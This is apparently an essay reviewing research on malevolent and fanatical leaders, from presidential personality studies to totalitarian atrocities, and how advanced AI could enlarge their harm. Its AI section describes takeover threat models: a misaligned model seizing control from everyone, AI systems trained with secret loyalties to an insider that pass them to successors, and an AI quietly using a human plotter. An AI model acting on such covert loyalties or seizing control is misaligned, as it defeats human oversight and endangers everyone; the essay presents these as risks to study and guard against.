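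Economic growth is also a poor proxy for atrocity. Jones and Olken checked whether wars and civil wars became more or less common after a leader's death, and found no unusual change. They warn that conflicts are rare, so their sample may have been too small to detect an effect. In a later study, they compared assassination attempts that killed the leader with attempts that failed, because luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds, as it did in Munich. Countries were about 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after an attempt failed. This is better evidence that autocrats shape political institutions, though the study did not measure their characters either.

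### American presidents and the use of force

Like Lilienfeld and colleagues, several political scientists have used biographers' ratings to measure the personalities of American presidents. They have compared these ratings with foreign policy.

Gallagher and Allen (2014), in *Presidential Personality*, used the Big Five, a standard model that divides personality into five broad traits and many narrower ones. Presidents who scored high on excitement seeking were more likely to use force to achieve their foreign policy aims. Those who scored high on openness to action, a liking for new activities, were less consistent in their decisions about using force. This inconsistency could also be dangerous, because an opponent who cannot predict a president may push too far.

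John Harden measured narcissism in the 19 US presidents from McKinley to George W. Bush by high assertiveness and excitement seeking together with low modesty, compliance and straightforwardness. Lyndon Johnson, Theodore Roosevelt and Richard Nixon scored highest. Harden then counted the disputes in which the United States threatened, displayed or used force against another great power without seeking allies' support. *U.S. Presidents' narcissism linked to international conflict* (2021) reports that the chance of at least one such dispute in a given year was about 4% under an average president, 29% under the most narcissistic and below 1% under the least. Harden adjusted for the Cold War, recessions, the president's party and several other influences.

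A ratio of more than six to one is large, but it depends on a handful of men, and hindsight may have influenced how they were rated. Harden's count also leaves out a great deal of violence. McKinley, the least narcissistic of the 19, took the United States to war with Spain, which was no longer a great power, and then conquered the Philippines in a war in which a very large number of Filipinos died.

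Other results are less clear. Gallagher's dissertation, *Who Ups the Ante?*, reported mixed findings for particular traits related to risk, but concluded that leaders' general willingness to take risks affects their decisions to start conflicts. A thesis, *American presidents, their personal and psychological characteristics*, found that these characteristics may reveal little about which presidents use force, but that there have been too few presidents to be sure. *Why Leaders Fight*, a book by Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis, covers leaders worldwide and focuses on what they did before taking office, such as military service. It concludes that who holds office has a critical effect on when countries go to war, within limits set by domestic institutions and the international system.

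None of these studies measured malevolence. Excitement seeking and assertiveness are closer to boldness. Courts, elections and Congress also constrain American presidents, so their records cannot show what a callous person would do without those constraints.

### Stalin's successors and other milder autocrats

Althaus and Baumann's comparison of Stalin with Khrushchev and Gorbachev is more convincing when limited to the months after Stalin died in March 1953. The Communist Party, its ideology and the secret police remained in place. Yet within about a month, the new leaders announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners and dropped a case against mostly Jewish doctors, which many had feared would start a new purge. In July the fighting in Korea stopped. It is hard to believe that so much would have changed so quickly if Stalin had lived.

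However, the man behind the amnesty was Lavrentiy Beria, a torturer and rapist who had run Stalin's secret police. Beria wanted popular support in the struggle to succeed Stalin. Replacing the ruler evidently changed what the state did, but that took only a man with different interests, not a kinder one. Defenders of the malevolence argument can answer that Beria had not yet secured his position, and that Glad's theory predicts restraint until a tyrant has beaten his rivals. His colleagues had him arrested that June and shot in December, so no one knows how he would have ruled once secure.

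Khrushchev's situation also differed from Stalin's. Stalin had already forced the peasants onto collective farms and killed anyone who might have replaced him, so Khrushchev had less to gain from terror. The surviving leaders had spent years afraid of being next, and they had good reason to prevent any one of them from using terror that way again. When they removed Khrushchev in 1964, they gave him a pension. Gorbachev came to power more than 30 years after Stalin's death, in a stagnating country with nuclear weapons and no serious fear of invasion. His character may have been decisive, but his circumstances were also very different from Stalin's.

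Althaus and Baumann also list men who gained power in fairly autocratic systems and used it comparatively well: Juan Carlos I of Spain, Atatürk, Gorbachev, Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius. They suggest that these men had more benevolent personalities than Hitler, Mao and Stalin. This is probably true, but the reasoning is partly circular, since people judge the men's characters by what they did. Some were also less benign, or less powerful, than the list implies. Atatürk was president when the Turkish army killed thousands of Kurds in Dersim in 1937 and 1938. Lee jailed opponents without trial, though he had to win elections.

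The most useful example is Juan Carlos, whom Franco chose as his successor and left most of the powers of a dictator. He helped to give them away within about three years. Many Spanish politicians and businesspeople wanted democracy by then, so Spain might have become a democracy under a different king too. Still, Juan Carlos could have resisted, and people would probably have died if he had. Examples like this refute the view that absolute power always produces atrocities. But they cannot show how much of the difference between rulers is due to personality, because Althaus and Baumann picked them for their good outcomes, just as writers on tyranny pick theirs for bad ones.

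### The institutional objection

In the comments on the 2020 essay, one reader argued that it attributed too much to personality. He relied on selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and other political scientists developed to explain why bad policies so often keep rulers in office. According to this theory, every ruler needs the support of some group to stay in power and serves that group first.

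The number of supporters a ruler depends on makes a large difference. If a ruler has $100 million to spend on supporters and depends on 100 generals, he can give each $1 million, and they will defend him whatever happens to everyone else. If he depends on five million voters, he can give them only $20 each, so he will do better to build roads and hospitals that they can all use. A selfish ruler will therefore govern well in a democracy and badly in a dictatorship. The commenter added that supporters need not like one another. Göring, Himmler and Bormann were rivals, but each relied on Hitler for his position and his share of the plunder.

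Bueno de Mesquita's favourite example is Leopold II, who ruled two countries at once. As king of the Belgians he needed parliament's support, and during his reign the country grew richer and more people gained the vote. In the Congo, which he owned personally, he needed only the armed men who collected his rubber. They took hostages, burned villages and cut off hands, and millions of Congolese died. Leopold's personality was the same in both places, so it cannot explain why one population suffered so much more than the other.

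A leader's personality may still help explain what happened in the Congo. A less greedy owner with the same unlimited power might have stopped when missionaries reported the mutilations. On this view, institutions determine how much a ruler's character affects events. That fits the growth studies, which found the largest effects where rulers were least restrained. It also fits the case of Nixon, whom the commenter thought malevolent but who mostly refrained from having opponents killed.

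The commenter also suggested that purges are a form of coup-proofing, the political science term for making coups difficult. Generals are best placed to overthrow a dictator, so dictators move officers around, dismiss or kill popular ones, and build up rival forces such as the SS or Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Stalin's execution of Marshal Tukhachevsky in 1937 could be an example. If many dictators with different personalities purge their generals, self-preservation explains the purges better than cruelty does.

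Another participant replied that moving an officer to a distant garrison is very different from shooting him, and that many people would rather resign or flee than kill to stay in power. The commenter agreed that plenty of leaders have stepped down after losing their supporters, and took this as strong evidence that personality matters. Both accepted that coup-proofing cannot explain violence against people who had no chance of seizing power. This is the most important limit on the objection, because most victims of Hitler, Stalin and Mao were peasants or members of persecuted minorities.

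The commenter supported the objection with a 2008 paper by the political scientist James Vreeland, who used torture ratings on a five-point scale for 109 dictatorships between 1985 and 1996. Dictatorships where more than one party was legal tortured more, with an average rating of 3.1 compared with 2.8 elsewhere. Vreeland argues that when a regime permits some dissent, people test the limits and some of them go too far. Where everyone knows that dissent is hopeless, fewer people try it, so the police have fewer people to torture. If he is right, a ruler whose regime tortures more is not necessarily crueler, because a low rate of torture may mean that people are too frightened to dissent.

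The other participant replied that the data begin in 1985, so they leave out the three dictators who matter most to the argument, and that the difference is small, at about 30% of a standard deviation. If the ratings followed bell curves, a randomly chosen multi-party dictatorship would have the worse rating only about 58% of the time. The commenter conceded that personality could still matter a lot, and might even explain most of the variation.

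The worry is about extremes, which an average does not measure. One-party states could have less torture than others in a typical year and still produce the worst rulers, because nothing in them can stop such a ruler. Jones and Olken's findings suggest something similar for economic growth, since leaders affected it most in autocracies without parties.

### Dark traits and extremism

The commenter also argued that Hitler, Stalin and Mao were much more ideological than most modern dictators and may have been carrying out programmes they sincerely believed in. He didn't put much weight on this argument, but it is a more serious rival to the 2020 essay's explanation than selectorate theory, because it can explain the killing of people who threatened nobody.

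Althaus and Baumann answered that malevolent people are more likely to adopt dangerous ideologies in the first place. They cited four studies, published between 2013 and 2019, that connect dark tetrad traits with political extremism, including support for political violence. If dark traits push people towards violent ideologies, then personality and ideology are not separate explanations, and attributing everything an ideological dictator did to his ideology would understate the effect of his personality.

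This evidence concerns attitudes, mostly those of ordinary people filling in questionnaires, very few of whom will ever join an extremist movement, let alone lead one. The questions about dark traits also overlap with those about extremism. Someone who agrees that people who cross him always regret it has already endorsed a kind of violence, so he is likely to endorse political violence too. The causation could also be reversed, since years in a violent movement can make people callous. The studies make it plausible that dark traits lead people to join extremist movements, but they don't show how large the effect is.

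### Ideological fanaticism as a cause of atrocities

Althaus and other co-authors later took up the rival explanation themselves. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, which cites work from 2025, defines a fanatic by a combination of three characteristics:

- absolute certainty about facts and morals;
- a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them";
- a willingness to use any means, including extreme violence.

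All three traits have to be present. A Nazi who lacked certainty might change his mind, and one who rejected violence would hurt far fewer people. The essay distinguishes fanaticism from strong moral conviction like Martin Luther King's. King had radical aims, but he stayed open to evidence, sought allies among his opponents' group and rejected violence.

Althaus and his co-authors collected 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, 266 million in total. The ten worst account for 181 million of these deaths. In eight of the ten, including the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China and the crimes of Hitler, Stalin and Mao, they judged fanaticism to be one of the handful of most important causes. The exceptions were the First World War and Leopold's Congo. They also sorted the deaths by the kind of regime and motive responsible:

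| Responsible for the deaths | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fanatical actors | 174 million | 69% |
| Non-fanatical actors | 40 million | 16% |
| Totalitarian regimes | 153 million | 60% |
| Authoritarian regimes | 76 million | 30% |
| Democracies | not stated | under 3% |

The figures for motives and for regimes are two breakdowns of the same deaths. The shares imply a total of roughly 250 million, less than the 266 million given for all the episodes. About 15% of the deaths fall under neither motive.

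These numbers are less exact than they look. Althaus and his co-authors say they are not historians and are unsure about many of their classifications. They counted the Second World War as three events, and a different grouping would change which atrocities make the top ten. They left out accidental famines, so the totals depend heavily on how many of the starvation deaths under Stalin and Mao one counts as deliberate killings. The table excludes most deaths in the Atlantic and Arab slave trades, which each killed over 15 million people, because they happened before 1800. A longer period would include more killing for profit. Althaus and his co-authors are still confident that fanaticism contributed to most deaths from mass violence since 1800, and modest changes to the classifications would not change that conclusion.

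"Contributed to" is a weak claim, however, and the same episodes would support a similar claim about malevolence. The essay says that leaders of fanatical movements almost always have highly elevated dark traits, and it lists leaders' personalities among the other causes of atrocities. If nearly every case has both a fanatical ideology and a malevolent leader, death tolls can't show how much each contributed. Separating their effects would require studying fanatical movements with kind leaders and malevolent dictators without an ideology, including those that killed few people.

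The essay's comparison between North and South Korea has a related weakness. The North and South had much in common before Korea was divided in the 1940s, and South Koreans are now more than 20 times richer and far freer. Althaus and his co-authors call this almost a natural experiment on fanaticism, though they acknowledge that other factors contributed. But the two states also had different economic systems, allies and rulers, and South Korea was a dictatorship for much of its economic rise.

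On LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, one commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* pointed out that the Mongols killed on a huge scale without hating their victims' beliefs, and tolerated many religions. He argued that ideology gets the blame for killing that would have happened anyway. He thought the real danger was an imbalance of power, because the Mongols and the European colonisers attacked people who could not defend themselves. But he accepted that ideology caused some useless slaughter, such as Stalin's Great Purge.

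One of the essay's authors answered that Genghis Khan seems to have believed that heaven had granted him the world. He also argued that much depends on the values of whoever is strongest, since great-power wars and mass atrocities were comparatively rare from about 1990 to 2015, when the United States had overwhelming power. The first reply shows a problem with the concept of fanaticism, because nearly all conquerors in history would count as fanatics if believing in one's divine destiny were enough to suggest it.

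The same problem came up over Indonesia, where the army and its allies, with American encouragement, killed between 500,000 and a million people in a campaign against communists in 1965 and 1966. A critic on the EA Forum attributed this crime to people who saw themselves as rational defenders of freedom. The reply was that fanatical anti-communism had largely driven it. That may well be right, but if most mass killings can be classed as fanatical after the fact, fanaticism will always appear to explain most of them.

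Althaus and Baumann concentrated on personality in the 2020 essay because fewer people worked on it. The later essay also treats fanaticism as a danger, one that overlaps with malevolence. Many fanatics lack dark traits and commit atrocities out of sincere conviction, sometimes sacrificing their own lives, whereas malevolent people usually act out of self-interest. Fanaticism and malevolence can also reinforce each other. A narcissist may invent or adapt a creed that puts him at its centre, and so attract followers too devoted to notice what he is like.

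Fanatics probably also far outnumber people with extreme dark traits. Using support for ideological violence as a rough guide, Althaus and his co-authors estimate that there are between 500 million and one billion fanatics, though they stress that the number depends heavily on where one draws the line. They also surveyed 1,084 people in six countries about punishing the wicked, and counted those who agreed that we should create hell if it did not exist, separately chose "forever" as the right length for unbearable pain, and thought that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% met all three conditions, as did 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. With fewer than 200 people per country on average, each figure could easily be off by five percentage points, and condemning imaginary sinners in a survey has no consequences. But this combination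 of answers is harder to explain as a slip or a joke than agreement with a single statement.

Althaus and his co-authors therefore mostly recommend protecting liberal democracies, reducing polarisation, preventing coups and keeping advanced AI away from both fanatical and malevolent people. They admit that most of these ideas are not new. Personality tests, which were central to the 2020 proposals, would catch only fanatics who also have dark traits.

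## How advanced AI would enlarge the harm

Dictators have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and they have all been mortal. Sufficiently advanced AI might remove both limits. Althaus and Baumann described four ways such technology could make a malevolent person dangerous to the long-term future: reckless AI development, threats and failed bargaining, new means of acting on sadism, and permanent rule. They gave each only a few sentences, and later writers have filled in many of the steps.

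### Recklessness in building AI

Suppose the head of a leading AI project sees test results suggesting that a new model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals the people in charge of it did not intend. The project would lose its lead over its rivals if it waited. A reckless leader ignores the results, gets rid of the staff who object and deploys the model. If the model is capable enough, it may take control from everyone, including the leader, and humanity may not survive.

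Althaus and Baumann cite two studies that link dark triad traits, particularly psychopathy, to extreme risk-taking. This evidence fits impulsive people best, whereas the leaders they worry about most are patient. A patient psychopath has good reason to avoid an AI that might kill or depose him, but callousness alone can still make him reckless. If releasing the model carries a 10% risk of killing everyone and otherwise gives him unlimited power, he weighs only his own death against that power. He ignores the eight billion other deaths that someone who values others would count.

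Even a decent manager could cause this kind of disaster by releasing the same model out of overconfidence or fear that a worse rival will win.

### Threats and failed bargaining

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 points, and each has an even chance of winning a war but would lose 20 points from the fighting whether or not it won. Each expects 50 − 20 = 30 points from war, so both gain from any division that gives each more than 30.

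Now suppose one state has a leader who ignores the losses from war because his subjects bear them. He expects 50 points from fighting and will reject any settlement that gives him less. If he also enjoys the other side's suffering, and this pleasure is worth 25 points to him, he expects 75 points from fighting. The other state will give up at most 70, so no settlement is possible.

Mistrust makes bargaining harder still. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and his co-authors argue that people believe a fanatic's threats more readily than his promises. The same is probably true of a ruler known for betraying his allies. Finland went to war with the Soviet Union in 1939 partly because it could not trust Stalin to stop at the territory he was demanding. Hitler broke his pact with Stalin less than two years later.

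Advanced AI could give both sides of a conflict more harmful weapons and make new threats possible. A ruler might threaten to create and torment vast numbers of conscious digital minds unless a more compassionate opponent gives in. If he doesn't mind their suffering, he loses little by carrying out the threat, and doing so makes his next threat more believable. AI systems that bargain for him might also learn to bargain as he does.

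Althaus and Baumann cite two studies as evidence that malevolent people make more threats. In one, all three dark triad traits correlated with "hard tactics" at work, including threats of punishment. In the other, antisocial personality disorder was more than ten times as common among criminal offenders as in a comparison group, and 45% of the offenders had been convicted of robbery or extortion. This second result is nearly circular, because lawbreaking is one of the criteria for the disorder. More relevantly, Gallagher and Allen found that American presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force. This suggests that callous leaders fight more, but the finding comes from the same small group of presidents as Gallagher and Allen's other results.

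### Sadism with new means

Stalin's secret police needed prisons, guards and interrogators, and their victims eventually died. If digital minds can suffer, a sadist with enough computers could create victims, copy them as often as he liked and keep them alive indefinitely. He would need no staff who might feel disgust or pity. Nobody knows whether software can suffer, but life-extending medicine could also let him keep human prisoners alive to suffer longer.

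A sadist might not want suffering on such a scale. In the LessWrong comments on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one reader argued that power-hungry people rarely care what happens in other galaxies. He expected most of a dictator's universe to be fairly good, the regions in easy contact with the dictator to be worse, and only the places the dictator observed directly to be bad. Another replied that many people have ugly opinions about how everyone should live, and that an ambitious ruler would strip distant galaxies for resources before letting free people settle them.

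Althaus and his co-authors expect a galaxy or two to satisfy most people's selfish desires, whereas moral aims have no natural limit. Someone who enjoys watching pain can watch only a limited amount, but someone who believes that all sinners deserve pain wants them to suffer whether or not he sees it. In their survey, people who wanted someone to create hell tended to score higher on sadism (a correlation of 0.25) and on several questions about fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37).

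Even a sadist who cared only about his own star system could cause an s-risk. A single star might support 10²⁵ minds. If he ruled them all and tormented one in a trillion, he would have 10¹³ victims, roughly a hundred times the number of people who have ever lived.

### Permanent rule

The most totalitarian rulers have seldom lost power to their own people. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, that foreign armies overthrew the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge, and that North Korea's regime has lasted since 1948. Such rule has ended mainly through death, succession or invasion, and AI could prevent it from ending in any of these ways.

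Althaus and his co-authors think the very worst futures may come from AI that works as its owner intends, because aligned AI would obey a dictator, while misaligned AI might ignore or overthrow him. According to selectorate theory, a ruler has to serve the people he depends on. If AI systems could fight, police the streets, run the ministries and produce the country's wealth, he might depend on almost nobody.

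Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that as AI replaces human labour and thought, people will lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if AI improves only in small steps. A malevolent leader who came to power late in this process would find many of the usual restraints already weakened, even if no one had plotted to weaken them.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined deliberate seizures of power in their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*. They describe three dangers, which can occur together:

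- **Loyal AI.** A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally, and then gives orders that people would have refused.
- **Secret loyalties.** Someone inside an AI company trains its systems to serve him covertly. Governments and armies adopt them, and the systems build the same loyalty into their successors.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people control AI far ahead of everyone else's, and use huge numbers of copies to plan strategy, break into computers and design weapons.

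Besides proposing safeguards, "AI-Enabled Coups" concentrates on who would have the opportunity to stage a coup rather than who would be inclined to, but its analysis also matters for malevolence. Today a plotter has to recruit accomplices, any of whom might refuse or inform on him, and this should be harder for someone known for cruelty and betrayal. With loyal AI, he could do without accomplices. But if AI made coups nearly bloodless, they would also tempt people who shrink from violence. Althaus and his co-authors concede that malevolent and fanatical people might then be only somewhat more likely than others to attempt a coup. They see a much larger difference in what the two groups would do after winning.

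A ruler might also escape death by copying his brain into software (mind uploading, or whole brain emulation). If the copy kept his aims, the regime would never face a succession. Nobody can do this yet, and the copy's aims might change over thousands of years. But a ruler might not need to live forever if an AI kept enforcing his orders. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of Egypt's traditional gods. His successors restored it soon after he died, but an AI enforcing his orders could have stopped them.

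A ruler of the whole world would face no foreign enemies who could invade. A ruler of one country might also be safe if AI or space settlement made defence much easier than attack. Nuclear weapons already help protect North Korea, whose economy is only about $30 billion. Althaus and his co-authors cite a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus that gives a 74% chance that several powers, not one, will have transformative AI. They argue that a cruel regime with a permanent hold on 1% of the reachable universe could still cause astronomical suffering.

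### How likely the routes are

The Center on Long-Term Risk published a broader survey of how people might misuse AI. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, rated each type of catastrophe by how plausible it was and how likely it was to destroy humanity's long-term potential:

| Type of catastrophe | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| War made likelier or worse by AI | Moderate | High |
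| Totalitarian rule that spreads and cannot end | Low | Moderate to high |
| Gradual decay of institutions and security | High | Low to moderate |

Martin considered war the biggest threat because new technologies have often made wars more destructive and there are clear ways AI could do so again. He rated permanent totalitarianism as less plausible because totalitarian states are rare. He thought a modest increase in authoritarian rule was more likely and could be reversed, though he was unsure what very persuasive AI might change.

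Martin says these ratings came from intuition. The 2019 survey he started from is also weak evidence, since its respondents rated their confidence at a median of only 2 out of 7. His severity scale treats extinction and permanent tyranny as similar losses because both destroy humanity's potential. Someone who cares most about suffering would rate an endless sadistic regime as far worse than extinction, and might worry about it more than war even if it were much less likely.

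In one of his scenarios, "Hell on Earth", propaganda becomes so effective that creeds glorifying suffering spread more easily than gentler ones, and people's values change permanently. This could happen without a malevolent ruler. In another, governments introduce mass surveillance to stop terrorists from using AI weapons, and never end it. If a would-be dictator then takes over the surveillance system, measures against one kind of malevolent person could help another.

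### Buhler's conditions

*Breakdowns of conditions for malevolence to cause an AGI-related long-term catastrophe* (Buhler, 2023) lists what would have to happen for a malevolent person to cause such a catastrophe through artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. It distinguishes direct harm, in which an AGI comes to value death, punishment or destruction for its own sake, from conflict between AGIs.

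The most straightforward cause of direct harm is a person who already has malevolent values and gives them to an AGI. He might build the AGI in his own project, as long as other AGIs didn't immediately overpower it. That project could be a serious competitor all along, or it could rely on the leading laboratory's secrets, which he stole or got from a criminal. Alternatively, he might take over the leading laboratory's AGI as an important employee, a politician with power over the laboratory, or a hacker who corrupts the system beyond repair.

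Buhler also considers people whose values are nasty but not extreme enough to cause a catastrophe on their own. An AGI might work out what such a person would want after long thought and arrive at something worse. An error in training the AGI might distort the person's aims. The person might also attack a benevolent AGI so that it pursued the opposite of its original goals, which would be disastrous only if those goals had concerned well-being on a large scale.

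Buhler's list for conflict is the same, except that values that lead to fighting, such as spite, replace destructive ones. An AGI could then contribute to a catastrophe even if killing people is not among its goals. But conflict requires a powerful opponent, so this danger is greatest when several powers have AGI, whereas direct harm is probably worst when one ruler has no rivals.

Closing one path on the list leaves the others open. For example, good computer security might stop a thief but not a malevolent chief executive. Buhler gave no probabilities, and every number in the table is invented. The table follows one path, in which a malevolent person gains authorised control of a leading project. Each probability assumes that the conditions above it have been met. The last column shows how the final result changes when one guess varies across its range and the others stay the same.

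| Condition | Invented guess | Invented range | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People build AGI | 80% | 60–95% | 0.22–0.34% |
| A malevolent person controls a leading project | 20% | 10–58% | 0.14–0.84% |
| The AGI does what that person wants | 60% | 30–90% | 0.14–0.43% |
| He overcomes all rivals and restraints | 10% | 1–50% | 0.03–1.4% |
| His cruel aims last | 30% | 10–80% | 0.10–0.77% |

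Multiplying the five guesses gives 0.29%, or about 1 in 350. Halving any guess halves the result, so the condition with the widest range matters most. That condition is whether one person could overcome everybody else, and the risk varies fiftyfold across its range. Personality research cannot settle this question, which is about technology and institutions. Someone with firmer views on it would rank the conditions differently.

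The third row is awkward for AI safety researchers because raising the chance of successful alignment from 30% to 90% would triple the risk on this path, even though it would lower the risk of an AI taking over for its own purposes.

### Human takeover and AI takeover

In *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, Davidson (2025) leaned towards thinking that a takeover by humans would be worse than one by AI. He thought the AI models available in January 2025 were kinder, more patient and more honest than most people. Evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers can choose what to reward in an AI and watch it closely during training.

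However, the comparison is between the people and AIs that would actually seize power, and both groups are probably much worse than average. Davidson drew two bell curves to show how AIs that seize power could have worse values than people who do, even if AIs have better values on average. In this invented example, people's values have an average score of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. AI values have a better average of 1, but a standard deviation of 3 because nobody knows how they will turn out. If only those scoring below −2 seize power, the humans who do so average about −2.4 and the AIs about −3.6.

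Davidson didn't think the example settled the matter, because seizing power depends more on a willingness to break rules than on bad ultimate goals. An AI takeover would show that training the AI to obey had failed, but its values might still be fairly good. A human takeover would suggest a self-obsessed person with dark triad traits, and people can be sadistic or vengeful in ways that an AI probably would not be. His first version called people willing to take over "likely dark triad". The revised text, Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, says only that they are more likely to have such traits, which fits the mixed evidence on who gains power.

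The most important objection came from a reader of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, who thought Davidson was right only if alignment is easy, and expected it to get harder as developers rewarded AI more for results. Davidson had raised a similar worry, because he expected much of the later training to consist of automatically scored tasks, which reward efficiency and not kindness.

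Another reader argued that AI is more likely to cause extinction than people are, since almost nobody wants to kill everyone and most people want things from others. A third replied that past conquerors had practical reasons to spare some of their subjects. He thought that without those constraints, Hitler might plausibly have killed more than 95% of humanity and replaced them with AIs he preferred. The second reader answered that even a few survivors would leave some hope of recovery, unlike extinction.

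That answer is convincing for anyone who mainly wants humanity to have a future, but less so for someone whose priority is preventing extreme suffering. Tormenting people is useful for very few goals, so an AI with strange goals would probably have no reason to do it, even if it killed everyone. Such an AI might still create suffering as a by-product, as Tomasik warned in 2011.

A takeover by a person using AI may also be hard to tell apart from a takeover by the AI itself. A plotter would have to give his AI weapons and authority while hiding it from independent inspectors. He could find out too late that the AI had been using him.

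### Whether cruel aims would last

One reason for optimism about human rulers, according to Davidson, is that people with dark traits often hurt others to get something, and someone who already ruled a world of abundance would have less to gain. This could explain why such a ruler would stop purging rival generals. But Glad found that Stalin, Hitler and Saddam Hussein became more brutal once they were secure, and abundance doesn't remove pleasure in cruelty or the desire for revenge.

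Some goods also stay scarce however rich a society becomes. Only one person can be the most admired, which matters a great deal to a narcissist. Althaus agrees that competition for status could become more common as other goods become less scarce. He also expects people to argue less about jobs and prices and more about what they value for its own sake. If so, a ruler's ultimate aims would matter more in a rich world than they do now.

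Another hope is that cruel people would change their minds if they thought long enough. Some philosophers propose a "long reflection", a period in which humanity postpones irreversible decisions and works out what it values. A related proposal is to build AI that does what its owner would want if he knew more and were more like the person he wished to be. Both proposals work best if people's values converge. In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who asks whether people differ enough at heart that their values would diverge even after reflection.

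Althaus thinks some malevolent people approve of their urges and regard empathy as a weakness, while others dislike their urges and would get rid of them if they could. Those who approve might become crueller if they became more like the people they wish to be. Fanatics often reject the idea that learning more should change their beliefs.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes an imaginary theocrat who gets superintelligent AI in 2040, after overseeing the torture and execution of thousands. To change his mind, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. An AI acting in his best interests might spare him that pain and instead reshape the world to match his beliefs. The essay also cites a finding that about 20% of people in Western societies don't think their beliefs should depend on evidence.

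Nobody has tested whether ideal reflection would change a sadist's values. A patient adviser who knew everything might persuade someone who is stubborn in ordinary life, but the ruler would decide whether to listen. Reflection is a much better safeguard before anyone has absolute power, while cruel people still have to persuade others.

A merely selfish ruler would be less dangerous in some ways than a malevolent one. He doesn't value other people's well-being, but he doesn't want them to suffer either, so others could bargain with him. If his industries used digital minds that suffered, he might accept a slightly less efficient method that avoided the suffering in return for something he wanted. A sadist or a believer in eternal punishment would be harder to bargain with because he values the suffering itself.

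Selfish and careless people are also far more common than malevolent ones. If they were 20 times as likely to end up in control of advanced AI, a malevolent ruler would have to do 20 times as much expected harm to pose an equal risk. Extinction kills everyone regardless of who causes it, so he could hardly do that much more expected harm through extinction unless he were also much more likely to cause it. He could quite possibly cause 20 times as much suffering, however, because a selfish ruler would cause only as much as he found useful.

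## Whether malevolence can be measured in people who hide it

Althaus and Baumann hoped to identify malevolent people with manipulation-proof measures, tests that a clever and motivated person cannot easily fake. Psychologists have many measures of dark traits, but they have seldom tried them on people with a strong reason to deceive.

### Unaided judgement

Some experienced politicians trusted dictators. Althaus and Baumann cite Chamberlain, who believed Hitler for far too long, and Truman, who had the impression that Stalin would keep his agreements. Churchill reportedly said that poor Chamberlain had been wrong about Hitler, but that he didn't think he himself was wrong about Stalin. Althaus and Baumann also list writers and thinkers who praised Mussolini, Hitler, Stalin or Castro, including George Bernard Shaw, H. G. Wells, Jean-Paul Sartre, Simone de Beauvoir, Carl Jung and Martin Heidegger.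 Mao had many foreign admirers too, partly because of Edgar Snow's book.

Althaus and Baumann accept that some of the praise may have been political, for example to strengthen an alliance. This could explain the remarks about Stalin, whose army Britain and the United States needed. It explains Chamberlain's mistake less well, because he also made it in private. In September 1938 he wrote to his sister that he had seen hardness and ruthlessness in Hitler's face but thought Hitler would keep his word.

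Chamberlain was judging whether Hitler would honour a bargain, which even a callous ruler will do when it suits him. He evidently did not think Hitler was kind. Wells is a better example of misjudging a dictator's character. After interviewing Stalin in 1934, he wrote that he had never met anyone more candid, fair and honest. Many of the other intellectuals never met the man they praised, and their politics gave them a reason to think well of him.

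Some people recognised the danger Stalin posed. In January 1923 Lenin dictated a note urging the Communist Party to remove him as general secretary because he was too rude, but after Lenin's death the other leaders kept him in the post. Althaus and Baumann argue that suspicions like this achieve little unless everyone knows that others share them. Without objective evidence, people can dismiss an accusation as slander, and the accuser risks reprisals. A trusted test for malevolence might have reduced both problems.

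*What is malevolence?* suggests other reasons why people miss dark traits. Narcissists can be charming, and some people with dark traits say they have fooled their therapists. People may also wrongly assume that anyone with sincere moral convictions cannot be malevolent. Hitler avoided meat for moral reasons, and Stalin repeatedly risked prison and death for communism.

A more recent case is Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent donor to effective altruism whom a jury convicted of fraud in 2023. According to a reader's comment on *Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence to tackle x- and s-risks* (Harris, 2024), the podcaster Spencer Greenberg asked four people who had known him well whether he might largely lack emotions such as guilt and empathy. All four found this at least plausible, but none seemed to have thought of it before. They may have agreed partly because they already knew what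 had happened.

People are also poor at recognising lies. Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined experiments in which more than 24,000 people judged whether statements were true or lies. The judges were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

### Questionnaires

Scores on dark-trait questionnaires have some value when people answer honestly, but people can lie, which is a larger problem than limited self-insight. Studies cited in *What is malevolence?* show that people have at least partial insight into their dark traits, contrary to Cleckley's earlier view that psychopaths could not see themselves as others do.

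To measure faking, researchers ask some people to answer honestly and others to answer as if they wanted a job. Walker, Double and colleagues (2022) combined such experiments in *How much can people fake on the dark triad?* and found that people trying to look good averaged 0.40 standard deviations lower on psychopathy than people answering honestly (*d* = 0.40). Experiments on narcissism and Machiavellianism were too few to combine, and their results were inconsistent.

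Walker and MacCann (2024), in *Faking good and bad on self-reports versus informant-reports of Dark Triad personality*, ran a larger experiment with 834 psychology students. Some rated themselves and others rated a friend. The table shows how much scores changed when the students imagined that they, or the friend, really wanted a job:

| Scale | Rating oneself | Rating a friend |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable narcissism | −1.22 | −1.22 |
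| Grandiose narcissism | −0.10 | −0.17 |
| Machiavellianism, 4 statements | −0.62 | −0.71 |
| Machiavellianism, 52 statements | +1.42 | +0.62 |
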